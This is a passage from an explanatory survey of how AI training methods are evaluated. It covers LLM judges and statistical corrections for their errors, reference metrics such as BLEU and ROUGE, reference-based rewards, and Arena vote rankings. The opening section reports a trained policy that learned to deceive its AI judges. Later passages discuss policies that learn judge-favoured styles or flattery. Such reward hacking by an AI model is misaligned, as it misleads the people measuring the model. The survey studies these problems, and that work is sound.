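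Uneven scores would not have been a reliable warning sign. The first policy did much worse on hard prompts than on creative writing, but so did Gemma 3 27B, an ordinary model, which scored 12.0% on hard prompts and 68.8% on creative writing.

The experiment has several limits. GPT-4.1 and the gold judge both come from OpenAI, so it did not test a final judge from an unrelated company. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, and a newer judge might detect this particular strategy. Of the three starting models, only Llama produced a policy that did this well on Arena-Hard. The deception was obvious to anyone who read the outputs, so reading a random sample of them is an easy and valuable check. It would not catch a subtler flaw, such as a style that judges score highly but readers find dull.

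All of these policies trained directly on a judge's scores, so they had many thousands of chances to learn what raises a score. A judge-free policy never gets that feedback, so the experiment does not show that judge-free training produces the same deception. The likelihood of such deception should depend on the method. When the reward is computed from a model's own confidence, there is no reader for the policy to learn to fool. Most judges would probably mark down the known failures of this method, such as repetition and very short answers. The risk is greater with SpyRL, because its performers can earn reward by swaying the detectors' votes. Training the detectors should weaken tricks that hide spies, but not tricks that make one civilian look better than another.

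### A gain that an outside judge confirmed

Changing the judge can also support a result. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) improved the instructions for an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations, without changing the model's weights. A program called GEPA ran the agent and passed the judges' comments to a second model, which rewrote the instructions. The reward combined checks that the answer was correct, that each cited link worked, that the source was relevant, and that it supported the claim. Small OpenAI models judged relevance and support, and the agent also ran on an OpenAI model.

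On 500 new tasks that shared no topics with the optimisation tasks, the average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781. To check whether the OpenAI judges were favouring a related model, Lumer and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 score the original and improved agents on 12 of the tasks. The gain was 0.129 under Claude and 0.069 under the OpenAI judges. If the gain had come from a quirk that only OpenAI's models share, it should have shrunk or vanished under Claude.

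In a small human check, one author labelled 48 claim-citation pairs without seeing the judges' verdicts. The OpenAI judge and Claude each matched the human label 80.0% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Claude matched the human label on the source's relevance 91.1% of the time, and the OpenAI judge did so 77.8% of the time.

This is reasonable evidence that the improvement was not an artefact of one company's models. The judges only had to decide whether a page supports a claim, and a shared taste would affect that decision much less than a decision about whether a story is good. A program could also check part of the reward, such as whether a link worked. Still, 12 tasks are very few, and Lumer and colleagues call these tests spot-checks. The human labels show that the judges were fairly accurate on individual citations, but they do not measure the gain, because no person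 compared the agent before and after training.

The study also shows how much selection alone can inflate a result when a judge's scores are noisy. GEPA scored seven sets of instructions on 24 validation tasks and chose the best, which appeared to improve the score by 0.202. On the 500 new tasks, the same instructions improved it by 0.079. Reporting the validation gain would have overstated the improvement by a factor of about 2.6.

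### Correcting a win rate with human labels

If people label some of the comparisons, researchers can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it for AI judges.

Suppose a trained model and its untrained original answer the same prompts. Leave ties aside, and let t be the true win rate, the share of comparisons in which people would prefer the trained model's output. The judge has two error rates. Its sensitivity s is the chance that it picks the trained model when people do. Its specificity c is the chance that it picks the original when people do. The judge therefore reports a win rate of

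w = s·t + (1 − c)(1 − t).

The first part counts wins that the judge correctly recognises. The second counts comparisons that the trained model should have lost but the judge gave to it. Solving for the true win rate gives

t = (w + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

For example, if s is 0.9, c is 0.8 and the judge reports 62%, the true win rate is 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%.

The formula is accurate only if the values of s and c are, and training can change them. Suppose the trained model is exactly as good as the original, so t is 0.5. If s and c are both 0.8, the judge picks the trained model with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50, which is correct. But training may have taught the model a style that the judge favors and people don't care about. If the judge now picks the original only 60% of the time when people prefer it, c has fallen to 0.6. The judge then picks the trained model with probability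 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60, which looks like a solid improvement even though the trained model is no better than the original.

A correction based on old labels makes this worse. If the team measured s and c before training and assumes both are still 0.8, the formula gives (0.60 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.6, or 67%. With the new value of c, it gives 0.20 / 0.4, which is the true 50%. The human labels must therefore come from the newly trained model's outputs. Labels on the original model's outputs, or on a public benchmark's, can't show how accurately the judge grades the new ones.

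*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how large the error can be on real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions, so their true accuracy was known, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points ahead. The raw verdicts of a third model, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates from a single set of labels put Gemma 33 points behind. The 95% interval for that deficit was 19 to 49 points, so the corrected result looked certain even though it was further from the truth.

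The denominator, s + c − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates. For Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the 95% interval for the difference then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful. Fiedler advises measuring s + c − 1 for each model, reporting how much it differs between models, and drawing a weaker conclusion when the judge is poor or that difference is large. A before-and-after test of a training method needs the same check, with the old and new versions as the two models.

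Researchers sometimes have to assume that the error rates measured on a labelled set also hold for the rest of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers, which a model had classified as similar or not. The labelled set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, and the paper calls the assumption that the error rates also hold for those pairs "plausible but untested". The assumption is less plausible for an optimised policy, because training may have changed the features of its output that the judge misjudges.

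### How many human labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference is a more robust way to combine a few human labels with many judge verdicts. The judge grades a large number N of comparisons, and people also label a small random sample of n others that the judge has graded. The estimate is

(average judge verdict on the N comparisons) + (average of human verdict minus judge verdict on the n comparisons).

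Suppose the judge gives the trained model a win rate of 60% on 5,000 comparisons. On 200 other comparisons, graded by both the judge and people, the judge picks the trained model 61% of the time and people pick it 50% of the time. The judge therefore overstates the win rate by 11 points, and the corrected win rate is 49%.

If the labelled comparisons are a random sample of the ones being measured, this estimate has no systematic error as a measure of what the human raters prefer, whatever kind of mistakes the judge makes. If people had rejected nearly all of the deceptive Llama policy's stories, the second term would have cancelled nearly all of its 89.6%. The method also avoids dividing by s + c − 1, and a refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts track the human ones poorly. In Fiedler's biology example, the refined version correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points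 instead of the true 4.8.

The cost is that people have to keep labelling, and the question is how many labels a judge can replace. Dorner and colleagues, who presented their answer at the ICLR 2025 conference, measure this with the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many verdicts the judge supplies, it can make each human label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. They prove that no unbiased method of combining the two can do better when verdicts are simply right or wrong and nothing else is known about the prompts.

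Their main theorem covers judges whose verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds. For these judges, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge saves at most half the human labels. For example, suppose a model succeeds on 900 of 1,000 tasks and the judge grades 850 correctly. The judge makes 150 mistakes, more than the model's 100 failures, so its verdicts give little information about which tasks the model failed.

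This theorem usually doesn't apply to a head-to-head comparison between a trained model and its original, because the win rate is near 50% and a decent judge is right more often than that. The formula with ρ still applies. With t = 0.5 and s = c = 0.8, as in the earlier example, ρ is 0.6 and each human label is worth about 1.56 labels without a judge. Measuring a win rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 384 human labels without a judge and about 246 with one. Halving the number of human labels would require a judge that agrees with people about 85% of the time. If the policy learns to produce answers the judge favors and this lowers c to 0.6, each human label is worth only 1.2, so the judge becomes less useful for measuring that policy.

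Experiments give similar figures. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with expert verdicts, Dorner and colleagues found that using GPT-4 as a judge nearly doubled the value of the labels for some models but never fully doubled it. On multiple-choice questions, the savings were often much smaller. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the only exception was strong judges grading Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge express uncertainty instead of giving a flat verdict helped somewhat.

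Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Checking whether a page supports a citation may qualify. Judging stories is a less clear case. The judge has to predict which of two competent stories people will prefer, and that may be about as hard for a language model as writing them, even though most people can tell a good story from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one.

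## Comparing outputs with reference texts

Correcting a judge's scores takes fresh human labels for every new model. Researchers can avoid this by storing a good answer to each test prompt, known as a reference, and scoring every model by how closely its output resembles the reference. Translation and summarisation researchers have tested systems this way for over twenty years. The method still relies on the judgment of whoever wrote or chose the references, even though nobody grades the new outputs.

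### Counting shared words

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), assume that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Their metric, BLEU, measures closeness with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, p_n is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. A word earns credit only as often as the reference contains it, so "the the the the the the the" has a p1 of 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat", not 7/7. The score is

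BLEU = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for brevity. It is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output.

ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced for summaries, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the reference m and the output n, then recall is L/m and precision is L/n. Weighting the two equally gives

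ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

Suppose the reference is "the cat sat on the mat". The table scores a sentence that contradicts it and a fair paraphrase.

| Output | Words in common, in order | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat never sat on the mat | 6 | 12/13 = 0.92 | 0.49 |
| a feline was resting on the rug | 2 | 4/13 = 0.31 | 0 |

Both metrics score the false sentence much higher. The official summarisation evaluations that Lin describes counted only recall, on which the false sentence gets a perfect 1.

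Papineni and colleagues intended BLEU for whole test sets, not single sentences. They expected chance differences in wording between translations and references to average out over a test set, and on 500 sentences BLEU ranked three translation programs and two human translators in the same order as human raters did. But these differences average out only if they affect every system alike. If a training method moves a model's wording towards that of the references, the model's BLEU score rises even if its translations get no better.

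The evidence for ROUGE is narrower than its wide use suggests. Lin compared it with human scores for content coverage. Graders assigned these scores by checking how much of one human-written summary reappeared in the machine's, so they too were comparing texts with a reference. A high correlation with their scores shows that ROUGE can estimate coverage, but it doesn't show whether a summary is clear or pleasant to read.

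### Learned metrics

Newer metrics replace word counts with a trained model. *BLEURT* (2020) starts from BERT, an early language model, and trains it first on a large number of artificial sentence pairs and then on human ratings. The resulting model predicts a rating from a reference and an output, so it has some chance of matching "feline" in one with "cat" in the other.

For translation, *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) trained a similar metric on human ratings from earlier translation competitions, plus artificial examples of known failures, such as fluent text unrelated to the original. The metric can work from the original sentence, the reference, or both. Having a reference seems to help, since a version that always gets one slightly outperformed the flexible version in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025).

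A learned metric is a judge. The main difference from a reward model is that a learned metric usually also takes a reference text as input, but it can miss the same kinds of errors.

### Stored answers as a reward

References can also supply the training reward. This is simplest when a question has a short answer and the model writes some reasoning before answering. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VeriFree, which replaces the model's answer with the reference answer and uses the probability the model gives to the reference answer as the reward. Suppose the model would reach the reference answer 30% of the time after a given piece of reasoning. A program that checks answers would give a reward of 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, which has the same average and less noise.

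This equivalence is exact only if a single string counts as correct. When the stored answer is "8/5", the model gets no reward for any probability it puts on "1.6". Zhou and colleagues kept only training questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens, and they tested mainly on multiple-choice questions. On one broad test, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a verifier model supplied the reward.

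Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. If the stored answer has k tokens, with probabilities p1 to pk after the model's reasoning, then

r = (p1 + p2 + … + pk) / k

reward = r − r′, clipped to lie between 0 and 1

where r′ is the same average when the model gets no chance to reason. Subtracting r′ removes credit for answers that are easy to guess from the question alone. Averaging makes the reward less sensitive to one unlikely word. For the probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the average is 0.54, and raising the first to 0.05 changes it only to 0.55. The geometric mean, which is the length-adjusted form of multiplying, would jump from 0.18 to 0.32.

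RLPR raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across seven reasoning benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6, while training with a rule-based checker raised it to 52.6. These benchmarks have correct answers, so the gain doesn't depend on how closely outputs resemble reference texts, although Yu and colleagues used language models to check whether answers matched on the harder ones.

The logic fails for long answers for two reasons. First, thousands of different stories could satisfy a prompt, so the probability of one reference story is a poor guide to the probability of writing a good one. Second, the model sees all the earlier words of the reference when it predicts the next. Halfway through a page, those words largely determine the prediction, and the reasoning that the reward is supposed to assess has little influence. A reward that scores story plans by how probable they make a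 book's real next chapter has the same problem.

### Longer references

Some researchers have used references to train models on open-ended prompts, with better results than the cat example would suggest. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 889 prompts from a public voting site, each with two answers and a human preference between them. It used five references per prompt, written by language models, and predicted that people would prefer the answer with the higher BLEU score. This was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always picking the longer answer and about 77% for two strong reward models.

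Most of that accuracy came from the references. With one reference per prompt from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, agreement was over 72%. With references from a tiny Qwen model, the same formula reached only 60.9%, worse than going by length. A reference reflects its author's decisions about what to include, in what order and at what length, and the metric gives lower scores to outputs that depart from those decisions. Training against GPT-4o's answers therefore still favours GPT-4o's preferences, even though GPT-4o doesn't score any outputs during training.

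Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward. On four benchmarks with a language model as judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached with a reward model. Using a random number as the reward gave 35.3, so the training procedure alone does not explain the gain. Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of outputs without knowing which model wrote them. One rated the BLEU-trained model at least as good as the reward-model version in 67.5% of pairs. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward-model version in the remaining 47.5%. This human comparison is weak evidence that the two models are equally good, and it doesn't test whether training improved them, because it didn't include the untrained model.

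*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracts a checklist from each reference instead of matching all its words. GPT-4o-mini lists the key points an answer must cover and picks short keywords for each from the reference. The content reward for a key point is the number of keywords in the longest sequence that appears in the same order in the output and the reference, gaps allowed, divided by the length of the longer keyword list. If the reference has "revenue", "12%" and then "Asia", and the output has "revenue", "Asia" and then "12%", the score is 2/3. GPT-4o-mini also writes small programs that check style features such as length and formatting, and the final reward averages the content and style scores.

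The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, averaged over five open-ended benchmarks, at least three of which use a language model as judge. Every trained version used 10,000 prompts.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6 |
| Random reward | 12.6 |
| BLEU as reward | 31.6 |
| Direct imitation of the references | 36.3 |
| RLPR | 36.7 |
| Reward model | 37.3 |
| Reward chain | 39.8 |

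The imitation row matters most here because training the model to copy GPT-4o-mini's answers beat BLEU and nearly matched RLPR. On such prompts, a reference-based reward may therefore mostly teach the model to write like the references' author, and this can't be ruled out without an imitation baseline. The reward chain added 3.5 points to imitation. Its checks are rules, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both the rules and the references, and a summary claiming that revenue did not grow 12% in Asia would still get credit for every keyword.

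### Voting for the most typical output

Semantic voting needs no stored answers during training. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Voting*, designed it to do for translations and summaries what majority voting does for short answers. For each input, the model writes 64 outputs. A small separate model, SimCSE, converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions. A clustering program groups the embeddings, and the method discards everything outside the largest group. Each remaining output j then gets the score

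S_j = (1/N) × the sum of cos(e_j, e_k) over every other output k

where N is the size of the group, e_j is the embedding of output j, and the cosine is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way. The output with the highest score becomes the preferred half of a training pair, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected half. Training on these pairs makes the preferred output more probable relative to the rejected one.

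Jiang, Zhang and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on translating four languages into English and on summarizing news and medical abstracts. They graded translations with BLEU and MetricX-24, and summaries with ROUGE-L and BLEURT. Nearly all the scores improved, but by very different amounts. Llama-8B's ROUGE-L on news rose from 20.68 to 20.72, while Qwen-7B's on medical abstracts rose from 18.81 to 29.63. Formatting may explain part of the larger gains. Models had to put the final answer inside a marked box, and one base model scored 0 on both summary sets because it gave no valid answers. Since the training pairs contained only correctly boxed outputs, a model could gain points by learning to use the box.

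A deeper worry is that the reward favors typical outputs and the grades favor outputs that resemble a reference, and these may be the same outputs. Suppose the reference is like one more draw from the pool of texts that the model might write. Then the expected similarity between output j and the reference is the average similarity between j and the pool, which is almost exactly what S_j measures. Under this assumption, semantic voting picks the output expected to be most similar to the reference even when another output is better, and the evaluation makes the same error.

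The vote and the metric overlap only partly, because real references come from outside the model and BLEU doesn't compare embeddings. The harm from this overlap depends on the task. Wrong translations tend to differ from one another while correct ones are similar, so the most typical translation is often a good one. But an original story has less in common with other stories and with any stored reference, so both the vote and the metric would rank it below a conventional story of equal quality.

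Translation researchers call this kind of circularity metric interference. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) reports that it can persist even when researchers grade with a different metric, if the two metrics are spuriously correlated. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) takes more precautions. It reserves one model for selecting translations, grades them with five other metrics, and adds human ratings for one language pair.

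As a control, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected outputs. Models trained on the swapped pairs did worse than those trained on the normal pairs, and nearly always worse than the untrained model. This rules out the idea that training on such pairs helps regardless of which output is preferred. It doesn't rule out a shared preference for typical text, because training a model to write atypical outputs would also make its outputs less similar to the references.

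MetricX gives better evidence, since in this study it scored translations without a reference. Its scores mostly rose too. When Jiang, Zhang and colleagues ranked the sampled translations by votes and by MetricX, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) ranged from 0.10 to 0.24. Ignoring ties, that means the two rankings agreed on 55% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. So the votes carry some information about translation quality, though not much per pair. The summary results lack this support, because ROUGE-L and BLEURT both compare outputs with the reference.

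The method also made outputs more alike. The spread of embeddings fell from 32.60 to 27.26 for Qwen-7B's medical summaries and from 22.38 to 17.82 for its translations from German. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues suggest sampling more randomly if variety matters. Losing variety is probably harmless in translation, but a fiction model that keeps writing the same story has a defect that scoring each output separately against a reference would not reveal.

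### When two metrics disagree

The same study compared semantic voting with entropy minimisation, which here meant preferring the outputs the model was most confident in, and with self-judging, in which the model graded its own outputs. On medical abstracts, Llama-8B gave these results:

| Training | ROUGE-L | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.48 | 53.68 |
| Entropy minimisation | 33.86 | 51.62 |
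| Semantic voting | 29.69 | 54.03 |
| Self-judging | 10.34 | 21.08 |

Entropy minimisation raised ROUGE-L by 4.38 points, compared with 0.21 for semantic voting, but it lowered BLEURT. A paper that reported only one of these metrics could conclude either that entropy minimisation is clearly the better method or that it makes the model worse, depending on the metric.

The pattern appeared in more than one model. Entropy minimisation raised ROUGE-L and lowered BLEURT in five of the nine combinations of model and summary set with usable results, and the reverse never happened. A plausible explanation is that confident outputs contain more stock phrases, which match the reference word for word without conveying more of its meaning. BLEURT could also be wrong, because it was trained on ratings of older systems. Both metrics used the same references, so someone would have to read the summaries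 to determine which is right.

### References that guide a judge

A language model can also use the reference to judge which of two outputs is better. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five sets of human preferences. On average, 11 weaker judges agreed with people 79.1% of the time when given GPT-4o's answers as references and explicit instructions on how to use them, compared with 73.7% under a similar prompt without references.

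They then used such judges for training. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 prompts, at a cost of about $40. Llama-3-8B first learned to imitate these references. It then wrote five answers to each prompt and compared every pair while consulting the reference, and training favored the answer it judged best over the one it judged worst. The table shows its win rates in percent on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, with GPT-4 models as judges.

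| Training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 |
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Imitation, then ROUGE as reward | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| Imitation, then judging itself without references | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| Imitation, then judging itself with references | 73.1 | 58.7 |
| Imitation, then a trained reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 |

Imitation accounts for 60% of the total gain on AlpacaEval and almost half on Arena-Hard. Showing the references to the judge adds about 5 points on each benchmark over judging without them, as measured by GPT-4. The method also matches a reward model without needing preference labels.

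The choice of references weakens the result as evidence of quality. Shi and colleagues picked DeepSeek-V3 partly because it does well on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where it scores 84.8 and 94.9. A model that learns to write like DeepSeek-V3 should do better on those benchmarks even if their judges reward some habit of DeepSeek-V3's that readers don't value. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the references instead, the final model reached only 44.4 on AlpacaEval but 58.3 on Arena-Hard, so the measured effect of the choice of reference author differs greatly between the two benchmarks. For the Qwen model that Shi and colleagues trained, references also helped less on creative tasks.

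### Where resemblance is still informative

The case for comparing outputs with reference texts is strongest in translation, because the original sentence limits what a correct output can mean and learned metrics can draw on years of human ratings. If BLEU and a metric that uses no reference both rise, that is decent evidence that the translations have improved, as long as neither metric was used to train the model or select its outputs.

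References can also be used to test coverage. If a summary of a company's accounts has to mention certain figures, a program can look for them. A missing figure is a definite fault, but finding one is weaker evidence of quality, since the sentence around it may be false. The test also loses most of its value if the model was rewarded during training for including those same figures.

Comparing outputs with reference texts clearly reveals gross failures. When Llama-8B trained on its own grades in the semantic voting study, its ROUGE-L on news summaries fell from 20.68 to 0.08 and its BLEURT from 45.48 to 1.73. A change in style could not explain drops this large. The check also takes little compute, so a team can run it on every saved version of the model.

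Small gains are harder to interpret, but a human baseline helps. Papineni and colleagues found that a human translator scored only 0.35 on BLEU against four references, and 0.26 against two. Lin's software estimates a similar baseline for summaries by scoring each human reference against the others. Once a model's outputs resemble the references as closely as another competent writer's do, a higher score no longer indicates better writing.

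## Ranking models by public votes

Resemblance to a reference can show that a model writes like a competent author, but readers may prefer something else. Arena, a public website, lets people vote for the model responses they prefer. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and is now a company. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

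On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and then the site reveals the models' names. The site counts only votes cast before the names appear, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the launch announcement from LMSYS, which built the site.

### From votes to ratings

Ranking models by their average win rate would favor any model that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also works for ranking sports teams. Each model gets a rating R, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

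P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A program finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

For example, in 2026 Arena listed Claude Fable 5 at 1506 for text and Qwen3-30B, a much cheaper open model, at 1382. For this 124-point gap, the formula gives Claude a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.31)), or 67%, so visitors would still prefer the cheaper model's answer about one time in three. The formula also converts win rates into rating differences. If a trained model beats its original in 60% of comparisons, training has raised its rating by about 70 points. A win rate of 55% corresponds to about 35 points.

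The formula assumes that each model has a single strength, whatever the prompt. But a model may code well and write dull stories, so its rating depends on what visitors ask. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models with different strengths while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking, because its rating still reflected the earlier prompts. On the real site, they found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped receiving new votes. According to Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), researchers who checked rating systems against held-out votes found that Bradley–Terry was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons.

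### What visitors add and what nobody controls

Visitors bring their own requests, and most of them want a useful answer. They vote without knowing which company made which model. They also have none of their own writing to favor, whereas Arena reported in September 2026 that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Visitors would probably have caught the Llama policy that deceived its AI judges. In the original research paper, *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues found that the crowd's votes agreed well with expert raters' votes.

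Arena does not choose its voters, however. In its *FAQ*, Arena invites people to vote as often as they like, and the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes in one large sample from 2023 and 2024. Singh and colleagues say the users lean towards developers. They cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. At the time of their study, the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so users could not paste in a long report and ask for a summary.

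Some of the prompts are repeats. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025, and removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about 20%. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company that has one month's prompts therefore already has some of the prompts used to test models the next month.

Nobody checks that a visitor has read both answers, and human voters have biases of their own. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two that appeared in May 2026, in votes from a new format that interrupts ordinary chats with a comparison. Voters favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Arena added terms to its statistical model to correct for both biases. Like style control, these terms correct only for biases that someone has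 thought to measure.

Voters may also reward a confident falsehood. In July 2026 Arena introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact checks, which draws on more than 2 million labelled claims and gives the fact checks a default weight of 25%. Visitors have to switch this ranking on, so in the standard ranking a summary with a wrong figure can still beat an accurate but plainer one. In a controlled study, researchers can recruit the raters and set what they read and how carefully they check it.

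### Choosing the best of many variants

AI companies can test unreleased models on Arena under codenames and then decide which to release. From battles sampled between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants that Meta tested shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. They also warn that the version on the public ranking may not be the one people can use. This happened with Llama 4 Maverick, when Meta entered a version that differed from its public release. The sample ranking in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* lists that version as "llama-4-maverick-03-26-experimental".

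Testing many variants and publishing only the highest score inflates that score, even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a company tests ten variants that each have a true rating of 1200, and each measured rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 1215 on average. With 27 variants, it would be about 1220.

Errors of this size are realistic. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them.

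Arena published a reply that disputed much of the paper. The two scores had overlapping confidence intervals, it pointed out, so the difference was ordinary noise. It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many variants as the site had room for. (Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the ranking.)

The main disagreement was about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that these gains depend on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. That estimate is plausible if the variants are equally good. With 3,000 votes each against evenly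 matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 50 should score about 14 points too high. Arena also promised that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

Fresh votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing a variant that suits Arena's voters better. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different benchmarks. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models between them. If voters really prefer the higher-scoring version, it will score higher on fresh votes too.

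Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. That is true to the extent that voters recognize quality. If voters also like something that doesn't improve answers, such as flattery, picking the top-ranked model selects for that too, and new votes from the same public can't reveal the mistake. A team that used votes to choose among saved versions of a judge-free model would have the same problem.

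### Two votes can change first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) examines how few votes would have to be removed to change the top model. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) changed the top model from one version of GPT-4 to another.

Both votes were upsets in which the second-placed version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. An upset moves a Bradley–Terry rating more than an expected result does. When two models have equal ratings, the formula predicts half a win for each, so the loser falls 0.5 short of its prediction. A model rated 400 points above its opponent is predicted to win 91% of the time, so a loss leaves it 0.91 short. A careless vote in a mismatched pair can therefore move the ratings nearly twice as much as a careful vote between equally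 rated models.

This result mostly means that the two versions of GPT-4 were nearly tied. Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging votes to remove, and removing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. Basketball ratings were also fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed the top team.

The ranking on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert raters, was much more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions are the likely reasons. The experts can't be the whole explanation, because changing the top model still required removing 1.67% of the votes when an AI judge replaced them. MT-bench also compares only six models, so its top models may have been further apart.

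A test of a training method depends more on the rating gap between the trained model and the original than on either model's rank. If each receives 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% margin of error on the gap is about 18 rating points. That could be enough to detect an improvement if the trained model would beat the original at least 53% of the time, provided the two face similar prompts and voters.

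### Voters who became harder to please

Voters can change between one test and the next. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this with models that never changed, either because the company had published a dated, fixed version or because the weights were public. They analyzed 1,260,967 blind votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of these models, and compared each pair only with itself over time.

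The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. It rose for all fourteen model pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-to-late 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Chen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Harder questions don't fully explain the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after adjusting for language, difficulty, prompt length and other features of the conversation. Nor does the arrival of more critical visitors, because people who voted for at least a month also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers were harsher too, from their first recorded vote. Most likely, better models elsewhere raised people's expectations, although the data can't distinguish higher standards from closer reading.

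Choices between two answers were more stable. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January. (Its share did fall in the first months after May 2023, when there were few votes.)

This drift could invalidate a before-and-after test. Suppose a team asks people in January whether the original model's stories are acceptable, and asks the same about the trained model's stories in July. At 1.71 points a month, the rejection rate would rise by about 10 points even if training had changed nothing, and that rise would hide a real improvement of the same size. The same voters therefore have to judge both models' stories in the same weeks, preferably side by side.

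If that is impossible, unchanged models can serve as a reference. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift for each of 18 such models from pairs that did not include it. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The data end in August 2024, so the current rate of drift is unknown.

### How votes reach a judge-free method

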